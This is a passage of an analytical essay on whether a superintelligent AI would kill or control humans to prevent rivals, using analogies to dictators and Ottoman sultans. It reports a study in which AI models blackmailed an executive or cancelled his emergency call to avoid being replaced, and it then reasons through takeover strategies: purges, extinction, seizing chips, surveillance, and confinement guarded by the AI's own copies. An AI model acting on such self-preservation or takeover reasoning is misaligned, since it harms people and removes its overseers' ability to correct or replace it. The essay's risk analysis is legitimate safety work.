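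In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested whether 16 AI models would act against someone who planned to replace them. They gave each model access to the email of a fictional company, which showed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent. In a more contrived test, the executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and most of the models cancelled the call for help in at least some runs. These results make it harder to dismiss the idea that an AI would harm someone to avoid replacement. But they do not test preventive killing, because the executive had already decided to replace the model. A test of that would have to include people who could build the model's replacement but had no plan to. The models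 were also far from superintelligent, and the researchers had left them few other ways to stop the replacement. Claude blackmailed much less often when it said that it thought it was in a test.

### Many weak rivals

A dictator's most dangerous rivals are usually a few people with nearly as much power as he has. In the coalition example, three people eliminate a fourth because he would otherwise be strong enough to eliminate them later. No individual would pose that kind of threat to a superintelligence. The people who might build a competitor would be numerous and weak, and others could learn to do their work.

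Killing only some AI researchers would achieve little. An AI that killed the staff of one laboratory would delay a competitor, but researchers elsewhere could continue, and the killings might warn everyone else that they were in danger. In The Killing Game, rulers gain less from killing a rival when new ones appear often, so a selective purge of AI researchers is less likely.

But an AI able to kill everyone could stop new human rivals from ever appearing. A dictator cannot do this because he would have nobody left to rule. Ottoman sultans came closest when they killed all their brothers. They could do so because there were few possible rulers and they did not need their brothers to run the empire. For an AI that did not need people, all humans would be in the same position as those brothers. So having many weak rivals makes a small purge less likely, but could make extinction more likely.

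This conclusion depends on people being able to build a competitor before the AI could stop them. If the work took years and was easy to detect, the AI could wait until somebody tried. A dictator often can't risk waiting, because a general who already commands troops may need only a few hours to overthrow him.

### Controlling the chips instead

Besides knowledge, people need many advanced chips, a great deal of electricity and factories that few companies can operate to build a superintelligence with present methods. An AI could seize or destroy these and leave people alive. Ottoman sultans did much the same when they confined princes instead of killing them.

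MIRI's own proposals show how this might work. It wants governments to create an "off switch" for advanced AI by tracking the relevant hardware and allowing AI development only in a few monitored places. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, also from the supplement, says that a treaty to do this would need real monitoring and enforcement, and that the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons are a partial precedent. If governments could control AI development this way, a superintelligence could probably do it better.

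Soares could still give two answers. The first is that control would have to work for as long as people survived. Engineers may find ways to build powerful AI with fewer or simpler chips, and people who hated living under an AI would have good reason to look for them. The second is that control uses resources every year, while killing everyone has to succeed only once. This answer is weaker if the AI is very powerful, because control would then take only a small share of its resources. Another participant in the discussion of Soares's post argued that even several superintelligent police for each person would use few resources compared with those needed to keep that person alive.

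Confining princes was risky for a sultan because soldiers could free one and put him on the throne. An AI's guards might be copies of itself, with no reason to help a prisoner, so confining rivals should be safer for an AI.

In the model by Gregory and colleagues, a ruler kills many innocent people because his police cannot tell them from his enemies. An AI that could read messages, count chips and measure electricity use could find the few people trying to build a competitor, so it would have less reason to kill everyone else.

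An AI that can control people is therefore less likely to kill them, especially once it is strong. Even so, they might have little say over how they lived and no way to appeal against its decisions.

### Copies and successors

An AI's most dangerous rivals might be other AIs. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. An AI that expanded a few days faster than its competitors could end up with a much larger share of all resources, so they might all be unwilling to slow down to protect people. Most of the victims would then be bystanders rather than suspected rivals.

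Soares does not expect such conflicts to last long, because he thinks one AI would soon be far ahead. If several AIs were evenly matched, they might want human allies who controlled factories, weapons or power stations. Each AI would then have a reason to protect its own supporters and attack its opponents' supporters. Competition therefore makes many human deaths more likely, but makes it less clear that an AI would benefit from killing everyone who could build a rival.

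An AI's own copies are a harder problem. A dictator cannot copy his most loyal general, but an AI could run thousands of copies of itself. If they all wanted the same thing for the world, they would have no reason to overthrow one another. But if each mainly wanted to keep itself running, or if later training changed some of them, they could become rivals with the same abilities as the original and detailed knowledge of how it worked. Dictators have often treated the men who helped them take power as a similar threat, but an AI could not remove the threat from its copies by killing people.

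The AI would also have to be careful about building a more capable successor, which might have different goals and be strong enough to replace it. This is much the same problem that the AI's makers faced. If the AI could not solve it, it might put off improving itself. It would then stay longer in the middle position, strong enough to kill people but unable to control them reliably, and people would be in more danger as potential rivals. If the AI did solve the problem, it could quickly become so powerful that it had almost nothing to fear from people.
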